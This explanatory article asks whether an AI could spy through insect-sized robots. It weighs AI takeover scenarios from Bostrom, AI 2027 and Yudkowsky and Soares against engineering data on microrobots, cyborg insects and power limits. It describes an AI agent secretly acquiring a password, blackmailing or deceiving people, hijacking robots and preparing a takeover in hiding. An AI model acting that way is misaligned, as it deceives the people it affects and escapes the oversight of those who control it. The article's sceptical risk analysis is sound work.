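# Could an AI Be a Threat Through Insect-Sized Spy Robots and Other Robotic Agents?

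## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Engineers have been building insect-sized robots for more than a decade. These robots weigh about two grams or less and measure a few centimetres or less, and some fly by flapping their wings, roughly as a bee does. Writers on AI risk have discussed them several times, mostly as weapons for a hostile AI. A less dramatic use is spying. An AI might send a small robot to look for secret information that it cannot get over a computer network.

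In a hypothetical case that raises most of the issues, a robot no bigger than a housefly enters an office through an open window and settles on a shelf behind a desk. It films an employee typing a password and sends the video by radio to an AI system, which works out the password from the finger movements and logs in to the company's network as the employee. A week later, the employee still doesn't know that anything happened.

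The AI in this story is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or machines. One example is a program that picks out the useful seconds of video, tries the password, and sends the robot back for a second look when the login fails. A chatbot that answers one question about passwords is not an agent in this sense.

### Who is doing the spying?

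Two quite different worries fit the same scene.

In the first case, a person, a company or a state wants the password and uses AI to get it. The AI steers the robot and sifts the video, and people do everything else, including buying or building the robot, carrying it to the building and charging it. States have some interest in the hardware. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public log of AI incidents, which lists a Chinese military prototype as a hazard that has harmed nobody so far (*China Develops AI-Enabled Mosquito-Sized Military Drone*, 2025).

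In the second scenario, nobody asked for the password. An AI agent arranges the spying itself because access to the network would help it with some other task, or with a goal that its developers never intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, describe how an AI without hands could act in the physical world in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book. It could pay people to help, or blackmail or trick them into it. It could take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their owners, or a company might put it in charge of a fleet. They also think it plausible that such an AI would need no robots at all.

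People disagree about how far an AI can get without human help. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI-testing group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run factories, mines and robots with no human input. Cotra thinks that point is nearly here, and Lee thinks it may never come. The office case needs far less than that, since one robot and one courier who doesn't ask questions would be enough.

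For both versions, it helps to ask what the AI adds to a spy who already has the robot. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that an AI with no connection to the outside world threatens nobody, and that all the danger comes from the systems attached to it, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology. Since people already control those systems, Sotos treats the AI's first effect as adding to a risk that people already pose. By the same reasoning, if no human spy could get a password with a robot fly today, an AI would have to change the robot, its delivery or how the video is read before it could get one that way.

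### The texts behind the idea

The best-known early passage on this worry is one sentence in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book describes a takeover in four phases: scientists build a first AI, it improves itself until it far surpasses people, it prepares in secret, and it strikes. Bostrom suggests that in the last phase, tiny factories spread thinly over the globe might all at once begin producing nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like robots". He then adds that such an AI could probably think of more effective ways to kill.

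Bostrom's scenario rests on large assumptions about the AI. It has no rival of comparable ability, and it has a "technology research superpower", meaning that it is far better than any human team at inventing and modelling new technology. He lists surveillance, next to a powerful military force, in a table of what that superpower would allow, but he does not connect it with insects. During the secret phase, the AI acts on the physical world by hijacking robots and automated laboratories, persuading people, or buying services. Bostrom thinks one willing accomplice would probably be enough.

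In AI 2027, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, the United States and China have armed against each other by 2029. Their arsenals include swarms of insect-sized drones "that can poison human infantry before they are even noticed" and bird-sized drones to hunt them. By then the leading AI is well beyond the best human experts in every field. The special economic zones that the AIs manage were already producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The forecasters are imagining what two superpowers could mass-produce with a superintelligence designing the factories, rather than what an AI could improvise from a laptop.

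The insect-sized robots play no part in the takeover that follows. The two countries end their arms race, and in 2030 the AI kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones only against the survivors. The AI also doesn't need tiny robots to spy on the officials it advises, because they consult it all day and within months have told it everything important going on in the American government.

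Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, decline to predict how an AI would attack, but their best guess is that the method would be surprising. Their examples include a secret key stolen by filming a power light, radio signals sent from a computer's memory, and self-copying factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, modelled on algae. They mention an insect when they ask why people can't yet write the DNA for a tree whose fruits are bumble bees. They assume a mind that runs at least 10,000 times faster than a human one, a figure they repeat in the supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call the technologies in their extinction story speculative, including the "tiny molecular machines", and explain that they were guessing at what engineering near the physical limits would look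 like.

Figures in this literature can be repeated without careful checking. Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a paper on drone armies, cites a 2006 work by Robert Freitas for the idea that 50 billion microdrones, each weighing 200 micrograms and carrying botulism toxin, could kill humanity and would fit in one suitcase. That many drones would weigh ten tonnes in total, so either the weight given for each drone or the suitcase claim is wrong.

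Nearly all of this concerns robots that kill, and their plausibility doesn't make spying robots plausible. A poison robot has to touch its victim only once, and the attack can still succeed if the robot then breaks, runs out of power or is found. A robot that steals a password has to carry a camera or microphone, wait, keep its view steady and deliver a recording. These requirements add weight and use energy.

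In other respects the spying case requires less. It takes one machine, compared with billions in Freitas's scenario, and the AI need not be a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities would already be dangerous if they came to outnumber people and control more resources. Spying requires much less than that, because a single agent that can interpret video and use a login would be enough.

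The worry depends partly on whether a smarter AI could improve the robot itself. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without giving the animals that had them a matching gain in power. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nature has already set a lower bound on what is possible, since a bee weighing a tenth of a gram can fly, see and feed itself. This is a fair point about flight but a weaker one about spying, because bees don't transmit images to anyone else.

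Their own argument also supports the worry about spy robots less than it first seems to. They expect the worst surprises where people understand the rules least, above all in biology and the human mind, and they allow that physics may hold no superweapons that an AI could easily reach. Insect-sized spy robots depend on lenses, batteries and radio, which people already understand well.

### What the robot would need

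A flying robot can depend on outside help in three ways, and a video of it flying rarely shows which ones apply.

Sensing autonomy is the ability to fly using the robot's own sensors. Without it, cameras on the laboratory walls have to track the robot and tell it where it is. Computing autonomy is the ability to fly using the robot's own processor. Without it, a desktop computer has to calculate every wing movement. Power autonomy is the ability to fly on the robot's own energy supply. Without it, the robot has to trail a wire or have some other power source pointed at it. The World Economic Forum (2022) describes RoboFly, a University of Washington robot about the size of a real fly and slightly heavier than a toothpick. It is powered by a laser beam pointed at its body, so flying it in an office requires a laser there too. Its makers hoped to replace the laser with a small battery or with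 energy from radio signals.

All of this is harder for an insect-sized robot than for an ordinary drone. According to a 2013 Scientific American article on RoboBees, flying robots the size of bees, off-the-shelf motors and bearings become too inefficient at that scale, so the robots need specially designed artificial muscles. They also need miniature sensors to detect their surroundings and processors to determine their next action.

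Each of these parts has weight, and their total can't exceed the robot's payload, which is the mass it can carry beyond its own body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's body weighs 100 milligrams and its wings can lift at most 150. That leaves 50 milligrams, about the weight of two grains of rice, for the battery, processor, navigation sensors, spy camera and radio together, so a heavier battery means less weight is available for the other parts.

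A spy robot could learn a secret without recording it directly, by recording a side channel. This is a physical trace of an activity that reveals information, such as the movement of fingers over a keyboard or the sound of the keys. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a real example from security research, the theft of a secret key by filming a power light. A computer's power draw varies slightly as it uses a key, in a way that depends on the key, and this can make a power light flicker. An ordinary video has only 60 frames a second, which is too slow to catch the flicker, but a phone camera reads each frame line by line, so an attacker who fills the picture with the light gets many brightness readings from each frame. Researchers used this method to recover a 378-bit key from a Samsung phone by filming the light on a speaker that shared a USB hub with it. But the attack only worked if the phone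 used the key continuously for about an hour.

### The chain of conditions

For the office case to work, eight things have to be true.

1. The robot exists. It is small enough to pass for an insect, it has the three kinds of autonomy or some way round the ones it lacks, and it has payload to spare for a camera or microphone.
2. The attacker can obtain one. A prototype that only its inventors can repair is of little use to anybody else.
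3. It reaches the room, past doors, draughts and people, and finds the right desk.
4. It stays there until somebody types the password, which may happen once a day.
5. It records well enough. The keyboard or the hands are in view, in enough light and detail, or the sound is clear.
6. The recording gets out, by radio or because the robot itself comes back.
7. Nobody notices, then or soon afterwards. An employee who finds a machine on the shelf will change the password.
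8. The password is still useful when the AI tries it. The employee has not replaced it, and the login does not also demand something that the robot could not film, such as a security key in the employee's pocket.

The second and third conditions are probably the easiest for a state to meet, because it can pay for prototypes and send someone into the building with one in a pocket. They may well be the hardest for an agent acting without permission. The fifth and sixth conditions are about equally hard for both.

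The whole plan succeeds only if every condition holds, so its probability is the joint probability of all eight. To find it, one multiplies the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both of those, and so on:

P(all eight) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(8 | 1, …, 7)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose each of the eight steps has an 80% chance of success, regardless of what happens at the others. The whole plan then succeeds only about 17% of the time (0.8 to the eighth power). If each step has a 50% chance, the plan succeeds about 0.4% of the time.

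But the steps are not independent, and assuming they are can give a badly wrong estimate. One capable actor might solve several at once, because whoever can design a better robot can probably also write better software for steering it and reading its video. Suppose (again, the numbers are invented) that half of all attackers are experts with a 95% chance at each step and half are amateurs with a 65% chance. The average chance per step is still 80%, but the experts now succeed about 66% of the time and the amateurs about 3%. That gives 35% overall, twice the earlier result. A superintelligence of the kind Bostrom imagines is the extreme case of the expert.

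Dependence between the conditions can also work against the attacker. A bigger battery helps the robot stay in the room longer but makes it easier to see. If only large robots could wait long enough and only small ones could escape notice, each condition might hold for half of all robots, but none would meet both. Defenders may also improve. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives AI superpowers to only one side, and he considers what would happen if both sides had them. An office whose own AI watches for small flying objects would be harder to spy on than one today.

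The plan can be no more likely to succeed than its least likely step, however the steps depend on one another. If there is a 1% chance that a robot of the right weight can get its recording out of the building, the plan has at most a 1% chance of success, no matter how well the other seven steps go. Physical limits therefore matter more to the office case than general estimates of how clever AI will become.

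The multiplication gives the odds of one plan. It doesn't show that AI is safe, because an attacker can choose another. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the American government might respond to AI threats, calls its own takeover story "quite unlikely" as a single scenario, but adds that an AI able to carry it out could probably devise far more sophisticated plans. Bostrom holds that any concrete scenario sets only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the people behind AI 2027, predicts that AI will frighten people with hacking before it frightens them with bioterrorism. All three may be right about AI in general, but they give no reason to raise the estimate for an insect-sized spy robot, because engineers can weigh and test its battery, camera and radio.

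## What can insect-sized robots do today?

By late 2026, nobody had publicly shown a fly-sized robot that could spy on an office. Most of the abilities it would need exist, but they have been shown separately. An insect-scale robot at MIT has flown using its own sensors and processor, with power supplied through a wire. Others have flown briefly without a wire, powered by light aimed at them. Live beetles have carried a camera that sends video to a phone. Weight is the main reason no single machine does all of this, and it was already a problem fifty years ago.

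### The CIA's dragonfly

In the early 1970s, the CIA's research office paid for a mechanical insect that could carry a small microphone close to a target, so that no person had to go. According to the CIA's *Insectothopter*, a museum page about the device, the scientists began with a bumblebee but dropped it because real bumblebees fly so erratically that people would have noticed one hovering in place. An amateur entomologist on the project suggested a dragonfly, and a watchmaker built it. It was 6 centimetres long and 9 across, and weighed one gram at launch. Gas from a chemical propellant drove an engine that flapped the wings, and exhaust from the tail added thrust.

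An operator would steer the dragonfly with a laser beam rather than by radio, and the same beam would carry back the sound from the microphone. The CIA says the device had a range of 200 metres and a flight time of 60 seconds, but never entered service because crosswinds above five miles an hour blew it off course. Five miles an hour, or 2.2 metres a second, is only a light breeze, but the dragonfly flew at just 3.3 metres a second or so. If it were pointed straight at its target in such a crosswind, it would drift about 67 metres sideways for every 100 metres it flew forwards.

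Charles Adkins, the project officer, reported more modest results in April 1974. He wrote in a project history, published in the CIA's declassified file *Insectithopter* (2019), that "the ultimate demonstration of controlled powered flight has not yet been achieved". The contractor had used the laser to steer a gliding dragonfly on an indoor range. It had also flown powered dragonflies outdoors, in winds of up to ten miles an hour, but with fixed controls. These held their heading to within about six degrees, so they could miss a target 100 metres away by up to ten metres. Keeping the laser on the dragonfly was very demanding for the operator, and the contract ran out before anyone could develop a way to steer a powered one.

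Adkins attributed the dragonfly's 200-metre range to jet thrust, with "cosmetic" wing flapping. On its wings alone, it could fly at a total weight of 0.8 grams. The project aimed for a payload of a tenth of a gram, but the microphone was still too large and heavy when the work stopped.

A mission concept that the CIA (2019) released alongside the history describes launching the dragonfly from a car or the window of a rented room, within 200 metres and in plain sight of the target. No part of the agency adopted the dragonfly, and Adkins recorded that briefings had produced neither a user nor a mission. The two contracts had cost about $145,000, a little over a million dollars in today's money.

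Some of these problems look much easier now. Software could probably keep a laser on a moving dragonfly better than a person at a telescope could. But better steering wouldn't make the minute of fuel last longer.

### Robots that fly inside a ring of cameras

Robotics laboratories took up the problem again with lighter machines and electric muscles. Harvard's RoboBee made its first controlled flights in 2013. In 2018 the University of Washington's 190-milligram RoboFly, the laser-powered robot described earlier, lifted off. In 2019 a RoboBee with small solar panels flew without a wire under very bright light. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes the flights on laser and lamp light as short.

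Engineers have since made robots of this size turn somersaults, recover from collisions and move between water and air. Perching is probably the most useful ability for spying, because a robot hanging from a ceiling doesn't have to flap its wings while it waits for someone to log in. In 2016 researchers showed a robotic insect that clung to the underside of an overhang using static electricity that it could switch on and off, and then took off again.

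Nearly all of these flights took place in a space less than half a metre in each direction, surrounded by the tracking cameras that a robot without sensing autonomy needs. Outside the cameras' view, such a robot falls over almost at once. Its body is so light that it tips too quickly for a person with a joystick to correct.

In the summer of 2026, robots under a gram still commonly needed outside tracking, such as cameras, to fly well. *Towards insect-like distributed proprioception in actuators and appendages* (Hedrick, Gupta and Jayaram, 2026) notes this need and describes a 128-milligram flapping robot with thin films in its muscle and wing hinge that measure how the wing moves. The films are meant to let the robot one day detect a collision or a worn part. The researchers tested the robot on a laboratory bench, with the sensors' amplifiers on separate circuit boards.

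### The MIT robot

Hsiao and colleagues at MIT and Cornell put the sensors and processor on the robot itself. They released a preprint in February 2026, and *Science Robotics* published the work in November. They designed the robot with pollination in mind, which requires landing on a flower without damaging it. The US Navy and Air Force research offices and the National Science Foundation helped fund the work.

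The robot weighs 1.29 grams and has four flapping modules, each with a soft artificial muscle that changes shape when a voltage is applied. Its wings beat 330 times a second, close to the pitch of the E above middle C, so a person in a quiet room might well hear it. It is similar in size and shape to a microcassette, the small tape used in old dictation machines (Infobae, *El MIT crea el primer microrobot volador con sensores y computadora propios*, 2026). That makes it about five centimetres long, too large to be mistaken for a housefly.

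Earlier versions could not lift enough electronics. The team lengthened the muscles from four to six millimetres and changed the mechanism that connects them to the wings, which raised the lift of each module from 410 to 600 milligrams. The robot now has a lift-to-weight ratio of 1.9, meaning it can produce 1.9 times the lift it needs to hold up its own weight, electronics included. At a ratio of 1, it could hover in still air but would have no spare lift to climb or recover from a bump. The team estimated from earlier flights that it needs a ratio of at least 1.3 to follow a path accurately.

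The electronics weigh 244 milligrams in total:

- A motion sensor of 14 milligrams measures rotation and acceleration.
- A distance sensor of 13 milligrams times reflected light to find the height above the floor.
- An optical-flow sensor of 90 milligrams watches the floor slide past underneath, which gives the sideways speed.
- The processor weighs 7 milligrams.

These four parts weigh 124 milligrams in total, half of the package's weight. Circuit boards, supports and other small components make up the rest. The team could not make the boards as thin as possible, because the wings shake them. It used fibreglass 0.4 millimetres thick under the motion sensor to keep the vibration from spoiling its measurements.

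Software turns the measurements into a position in three steps. It first calculates the robot's tilt. It then uses that angle to correct the distance reading, since a tilted robot measures along a slant. Finally, it combines angle, height and optical flow to estimate the sideways speed. Three small calculations take less computing than one large one, and the processor can repeat the cycle 480 times a second.

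No sensor measures where the robot is in the room. The software gets its sideways position by adding up its speed over time:

x(t) = ∫ v(τ) dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = t

Here v is the estimated speed and x the estimated distance travelled. Adding up the speed over time to get the distance also adds up any error in the speed. The team puts the drift at about half a centimetre a second, or five centimetres after ten seconds. If it continued uncorrected at that rate, the robot would be 30 centimetres out after a minute and three metres out after ten minutes, which is enough to put it at the wrong desk.

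The main flights were these. The error is an average distance from the intended position that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Flight | Duration | Where the computing happened | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover 5 cm above the ground | 12 s | Desktop computer | 3.2 cm |
| Hover 10 cm above the ground | 12 s | Desktop computer | 3.7 cm |
| Between two points 40 cm apart | 7 s | Desktop computer | 4.5 cm |
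| Figure eight, 22 by 10 cm | 7 s | Desktop computer | 2.2 cm |
| Circle, 18 cm across | 7 s | Desktop computer | 6.1 cm |
| 1.2 m past obstacles to a sunflower | 30 s | Desktop computer, with a person at a joystick | Flown outside the tracking area |
| Hover 7.5 cm above the ground | 10 s | On the robot | 2.2 cm |
| Between two points 30 cm apart | 7 s | On the robot | 2.2 cm |

Only the sunflower flight left the laboratory's tracking area, and it drew most of the attention. An operator moved the robot's target position with the joystick, and the robot kept itself steady and followed the target. Shortly after take-off, the distance sensor detected the rising surface of a curved obstacle, and the robot climbed over it without a command from the operator. On a second run, with the obstacles closer together, the same trip took 15 seconds. The team flew a third run to check that the result was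 repeatable.

A desktop computer did the calculations for the robot's flight to the sunflower, and the robot used its own processor only for short hovers and two-point flights. The university's announcement, Zewe (2026), *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*, can give a different impression because it describes a robot "with onboard sensors and computation" that can land on a sunflower. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT’s tiny flying robot carries onboard sensors and computing for flight stabilization* is one of the few press accounts to make the distinction. The difference probably matters little for what the robot could do next, since moving the calculations on board barely changed the accuracy and used about a quarter of one of the processor's two cores. Moving the sensing on board had a larger effect, raising the hovering error by 65% compared with tracking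 cameras.

Power is a much bigger gap. In every one of these flights, the robot's muscles got their electricity through a wire from laboratory equipment. MIT acknowledges the wire, and Discover Magazine's *Bumblebee-Sized Robot Uses Its Own "Brain" to Fly* also reports it. The robot can sense and compute on its own, as its makers claim, but it depends entirely on outside power.

It also has no camera for taking pictures. Its optical-flow sensor forms a crude image, but the sensor points straight down and only measures how fast the robot moves over the floor, which would be of little use for spying.

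### How far is it from carrying a camera?

The robot could carry roughly 550 milligrams of extra weight, based on an estimate from the published figures. Its four modules can lift 600 milligrams each, or 2.4 grams in total. Dividing this by the team's minimum lift-to-weight ratio of 1.3 gives a largest useful weight of about 1.85 grams, and the robot already weighs 1.29 grams.

This would be enough for a small camera with its own radio, such as the University of Washington's 248-milligram beetle camera, described below. By this calculation, someone could put a camera on the MIT robot today and still steer it, as long as the wire stayed attached. Nobody has published such a flight, and the extra weight might upset the robot's balance or sensors in ways the calculation leaves out.

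Hsiao and colleagues estimate that onboard batteries and their circuits would add 1 to 1.5 grams, and that the robot would have to grow by 15 to 35% to carry them. Even without counting the larger wings and muscles, it would then weigh 2.3 to 2.8 grams, more than the two grams that usually mark the upper end of insect scale. The team expects fully autonomous flights "in the near future", and the robot's muscles would help because they keep roughly the same power for their volume when enlarged. But removing the wire will make the robot bigger and therefore easier to notice.

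McDonnell, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Design of a bioinspired robophysical antenna for insect-scale tactile perception and navigation*, call vision "impractical" at insect scale because it takes too much power, weight and computing. They instead built a robotic cockroach antenna that senses by touch. It estimates the width of a gap to within about 7%, uses only 32 milliwatts, and weighs 491 milligrams, twice as much as all the electronics on the MIT robot. Their objection is to robots navigating by sight, which is harder than recording video for somebody else to watch. A robot that sends its video elsewhere avoids the computing, but it still has to carry a camera and power a radio.

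Shrinking a larger drone is also difficult. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to scale a flying prototype of about 50 grams down to 0.7 times its length. Weight scales with the cube of length, so a perfect copy would have weighed 50 × 0.7³, or about 17 grams. The finished robot weighed 26 grams because, although the wings shrank as planned, the motors, circuit board and battery were only available in certain sizes and didn't shrink in proportion. The robot flies on its own battery and steadies itself with its own processor, which no flapping robot under a gram has managed for long, but its wingspan is about 60 centimetres.

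### The mosquito on television

The OECD's log includes a Chinese military prototype that the military channel of China's state broadcaster showed on 20 June 2025. Liang Hexiang, a student at the National University of Defence Technology, held the tiny winged machine between his fingers and said that such robots suited reconnaissance and special missions on the battlefield. Min (2025), in *China unveils tiny spy drone that looks like a mosquito*, gives its length as about 2 centimetres and its weight as 0.3 grams, with two wings that beat up to 500 times a second according to a Korean newspaper. The broadcast also showed a four-winged version controlled by smartphone.

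Reporters disagree about the drone's size. *China shows a 0.6 cm spy drone* (2025), a news story reposted by China Watch Canada, gives 0.6 centimetres in its headline but just over 1 centimetre in its text. DroneXL gives 1.3 centimetres. The differences matter because a machine 2 centimetres long has about 37 times the volume of one the same shape that is 0.6 centimetres long, and therefore room for far more equipment. Perhaps some reporters measured different prototypes, or guessed from the picture of the student's hand. DroneXL also calls the drone nearly invisible to the naked eye, which can't be right, because viewers could see it on television.

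What the drone can record is even less certain. Min writes that its body is full of surveillance sensors, but also that the broadcast did not reveal what data the drone could collect. A month later, *Insect-Sized Microdrones* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025), a commentary republished by the US National Defense University, cited the same broadcast and described the robots as carrying miniature cameras, microphones and environmental sensors. The label "AI-enabled" is also partly a guess. The OECD monitor's explanation for one of the news stories is that the combination of insect-like design and covert purpose "strongly suggests" that an AI system is involved.

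EurAsian Times' *Striking Display Of Tech! China Flaunts “Super Stealthy” Drone* notes that the makers have not disclosed the drone's battery life, range or payload. It also warns that a state channel may exaggerate for propaganda, and that outsiders can hardly check a Chinese military laboratory's claims. None of these reports cites a technical paper about the drone. Hsiao and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Lu and others, in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, on an insect-scale robot that lifts off at high speed, but nothing in its title suggests that it describes the drone shown on television.

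The drone's weight is a better reason for doubt than the broadcaster's motives. If the drone weighs 0.3 grams, that includes its body, wings, muscles, battery, controls, camera and radio. The MIT robot needs 244 milligrams of electronics to keep itself steady, without a battery or a picture camera. The beetle camera weighs 248 milligrams without a battery. In a 300-milligram drone, either those electronics or that camera would leave about 50 milligrams for everything else, including the parts that make it fly.

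A 0.3-gram spy drone that could fly with a working camera, battery and radio would be far ahead of anything in the open literature, and a student holding the drone up between two fingers is not evidence that it can do this. The drone may still fly, and later versions may record something, since a military laboratory may well have lighter parts than a university, and a drone that a person steers over a short distance might need fewer sensors.

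### Insects that carry electronics

A living insect can fly or walk for hours without a battery, so some engineers put electronics on real insects instead of building robotic bodies. The result is called a cyborg insect, and it often has electrodes that steer it. Min recalls that DARPA, the American military research agency, started a programme in 2006 to place tiny mechanical systems inside insects.

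The steering works by imitating signals that the insect already responds to. A cockroach turns away when one of its antennae touches something, so a small pulse of current from an electrode in the left antenna makes it turn right. In flying beetles, researchers have started and stopped the wings with pulses to the brain, and made the beetles turn with pulses to the flight muscles. prog.world's *The future of espionage* dates the first remote-control experiments to 2008 for moths, 2009 for beetles and 2012 for cockroaches.

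The electrodes don't have to control each leg or wingbeat, because the insect's own nervous system keeps it upright and gets it over rough ground. The MIT team needed 244 milligrams of electronics and years of work to do that. But the operator gives up some control. A cockroach can ignore a pulse, or stop under a cupboard because it is dark there.

Cyborg insects have already been used outside the laboratory. After the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in 2025, rescuers sent a small team of cockroaches with infrared cameras into the rubble to look for survivors, Discover Magazine reports. Hsiao and colleagues describe the operation as a success because the insects got through the debris and searched it, but they do not mention the cockroaches finding anyone. The operation is better evidence of how well cyborg insects could move as spies than of how well they could take pictures, because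 a search camera only has to pick out a warm body from cold concrete, which takes much less detail than reading a screen. The evidence about movement is also limited, because nobody was trying to keep the cockroaches out.

### The beetle camera

In 2020, a team at the University of Washington built the camera that comes closest to what the robot fly would need and mounted it on a beetle. It was small enough for two kinds of walking beetle, the death-feigning beetle and the Pinacate beetle, whose relatives can carry more than half a gram. The camera, its moving arm and its electronics weigh 248 milligrams, but according to prog.world, the battery adds another half gram. The full load is therefore about three quarters of a gram, three times the figure most articles quote.

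The video is poor by ordinary standards. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it is black and white, with a resolution of 160 by 120 pixels and a rate of one to five frames a second. Each frame has 19,200 pixels, compared with about two million in full high-definition video. The camera sends the video by Bluetooth to a smartphone up to 120 metres away.

The camera sits on an arm that can turn through 60 degrees, so it can follow a moving object while the beetle stands still. The team chose the arm over a wide-angle lens because a wide lens would have spread the same few pixels over a much larger scene. The battery lasts a little over an hour when the camera streams continuously, and up to six hours when a motion sensor switches the camera on only as the beetle moves. This works well if the view doesn't change while the beetle sits still, but a spy would want the beetle to sit still near a keyboard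 and the camera to switch on when the person moves.

The smartphone controls where the camera points but doesn't steer the beetle, which walks freely. Combining the camera with steering electrodes seems feasible, given the Myanmar cockroaches, but the electrodes and their circuits would add weight. New Atlas notes that the camera is also light enough for a tiny robot. For a flying robot, however, the half-gram battery is a serious obstacle. The camera and battery together would exceed the MIT robot's spare capacity of 550 milligrams, and that battery would power only the camera.

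Image sensors have improved since 2020, and Hsiao and colleagues suggest a millimetre-scale vision system from 2024 as a possible camera for a later version of their robot. They want it to recognise objects and plan a route, which does not require sending readable video out of a building. The 2020 beetle camera is still the most useful benchmark because its team demonstrated a complete system, of known weight, that sent images to a phone.

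### Small spies next to larger ones

Engineers solved most of these problems years ago in heavier machines. In 2008, engineers at Delft University of Technology flew the DelFly Micro, a flapping-wing machine that weighed about three grams and measured ten centimetres across. It carried a video camera and its own battery, and flew for about three minutes while a person steered it by radio. It was still above insect scale, but it came close enough to suggest that an insect-sized flying camera is physically possible. Keeping itself steady with its own sensors and processor is a further step. According to Hsiao and colleagues, the smallest flying robot that could do all its own sensing and computing before theirs was an 18-gram quadcopter from 2021.

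The small spy drones that armies buy today are palm-sized flying robots that weigh tens of grams and carry their own battery and camera. The best known is the Black Hornet, a miniature helicopter from Norway that several armed forces use, including the American one. DroneXL reports that the latest model, the Black Hornet 4, is about 15 centimetres long, with a radio range of 2 kilometres and better battery life and wind resistance than earlier models. It is too big to pass for a fly, but it can look through a window from outside.

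| System | Mass | Camera | Power | Endurance or range | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA dragonfly, 1970s | 1 g | None; designed for a microphone | Chemical propellant | 60 s, 200 m | Laser; steered only as a glider |
| MIT robot, 2026 | 1.29 g | None for pictures | Wire | 30 s in the longest test | Own sensors; own processor or a desktop computer; joystick for the sunflower flight |
| Chinese "mosquito", 2025 | 0.3 g (claimed) | Claimed, never shown working | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Smartphone, for the four-wing version |
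| Beetle camera, 2020 | 248 mg, plus a 0.5 g battery and the beetle | 160 × 120 pixels, black and white, 1–5 frames a second | Battery for the camera; the beetle moves itself | Over 1 h streaming, up to 6 h with the motion sensor; radio to 120 m | Smartphone points the camera; nobody steers the beetle |
| DelFly Micro, 2008 | About 3 g | Video | Battery | About 3 min | Person, by radio |
| Black Hornet 4 | Tens of grams | Video and thermal | Battery | Radio to 2 km | Operator, by radio |

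## How long could such a robot work, and how would it send back what it recorded?

The best insect-scale robot can fly on its own battery for about four minutes. A small camera can run on a similar battery for up to six hours if it doesn't have to fly, but its radio reaches only about 120 metres. A robot that spied on an office would therefore have to sit still most of the time, and its operator would need a receiver nearby.

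Engineers at China's National University of Defense Technology reported the four-minute flight in October 2026. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that weighs 984 milligrams with its battery. It is too large to pass for a fly, with wings that span 6.8 centimetres and a seven-centimetre arm above them that holds a damper to keep it upright.

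The robot's body, muscles and wings alone weigh 389 milligrams, without a battery or camera. This is another reason to doubt the 300-milligram "mosquito" drone that a student from the same university showed on television, though the university may have better machines that it hasn't made public.

During the four minutes, the robot ran at a fixed 400 milliwatts, rose until the ceiling stopped it, and stayed there until it came down. When it instead measured its height and adjusted its wings to stay there, it used 634 milliwatts. Based on battery tests, it could fly for about two minutes at that power. It also can't steer sideways, because all four wing muscles receive the same signal. According to Channel 24's *Найгірша серія "Чорного дзеркала" наближається*, a Ukrainian news report, the damper would also keep the robot from getting through narrow gaps.

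### Why flying uses so much energy

To hover, a robot has to push air downwards fast enough to hold up its own weight. If its wings sweep an area A and push the air down at speed v, the amount of air they move each second grows with A × v. The lift grows with that amount times v, and the power grows with the lift times v:

lift ∝ A v²

power ∝ A v³

power ∝ weight^1.5 / √A

Here ∝ means "grows in proportion to". The third line follows from the first two because a hovering robot's lift equals its weight. If a robot's weight doubles but its wings stay the same size, it needs about 2.8 times the power.

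It is hard to make such a robot fly longer by giving it a bigger battery. IEEE Spectrum's *For Micro Robot Insects, Four Wings May Be Better Than Two* explains that a bigger battery makes the robot heavier, so it needs more power and therefore an even bigger battery. The article covers a 143-milligram robot by Sawyer Fuller of the University of Washington, which could lift another 262 milligrams. Fuller estimated that a full set of sensors would weigh about 200 milligrams and a power system about 260, so the robot could carry either but not both.

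By the formula alone, a robot shrunk to half its length needs about 30% less power per gram, because it weighs an eighth as much and has a quarter of the wing area. But the artificial muscles that replace motors at this size typically need hundreds of volts, and a small lithium battery supplies about 3.7.

The robot therefore has to carry a voltage converter. The circuit that Lu and colleagues built for this weighs 173 milligrams, including the radio and height sensor, and wastes 55% of the energy that passes through it. Together with the battery, it makes up more than half of the robot's weight.

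### Could the MIT robot carry its own battery?

The MIT robot can steer, but it gets its power through a wire. Its wings use 2.04 watts to hold up 1.29 grams. A 200-gram phone that used as much power per gram would draw more than 300 watts.

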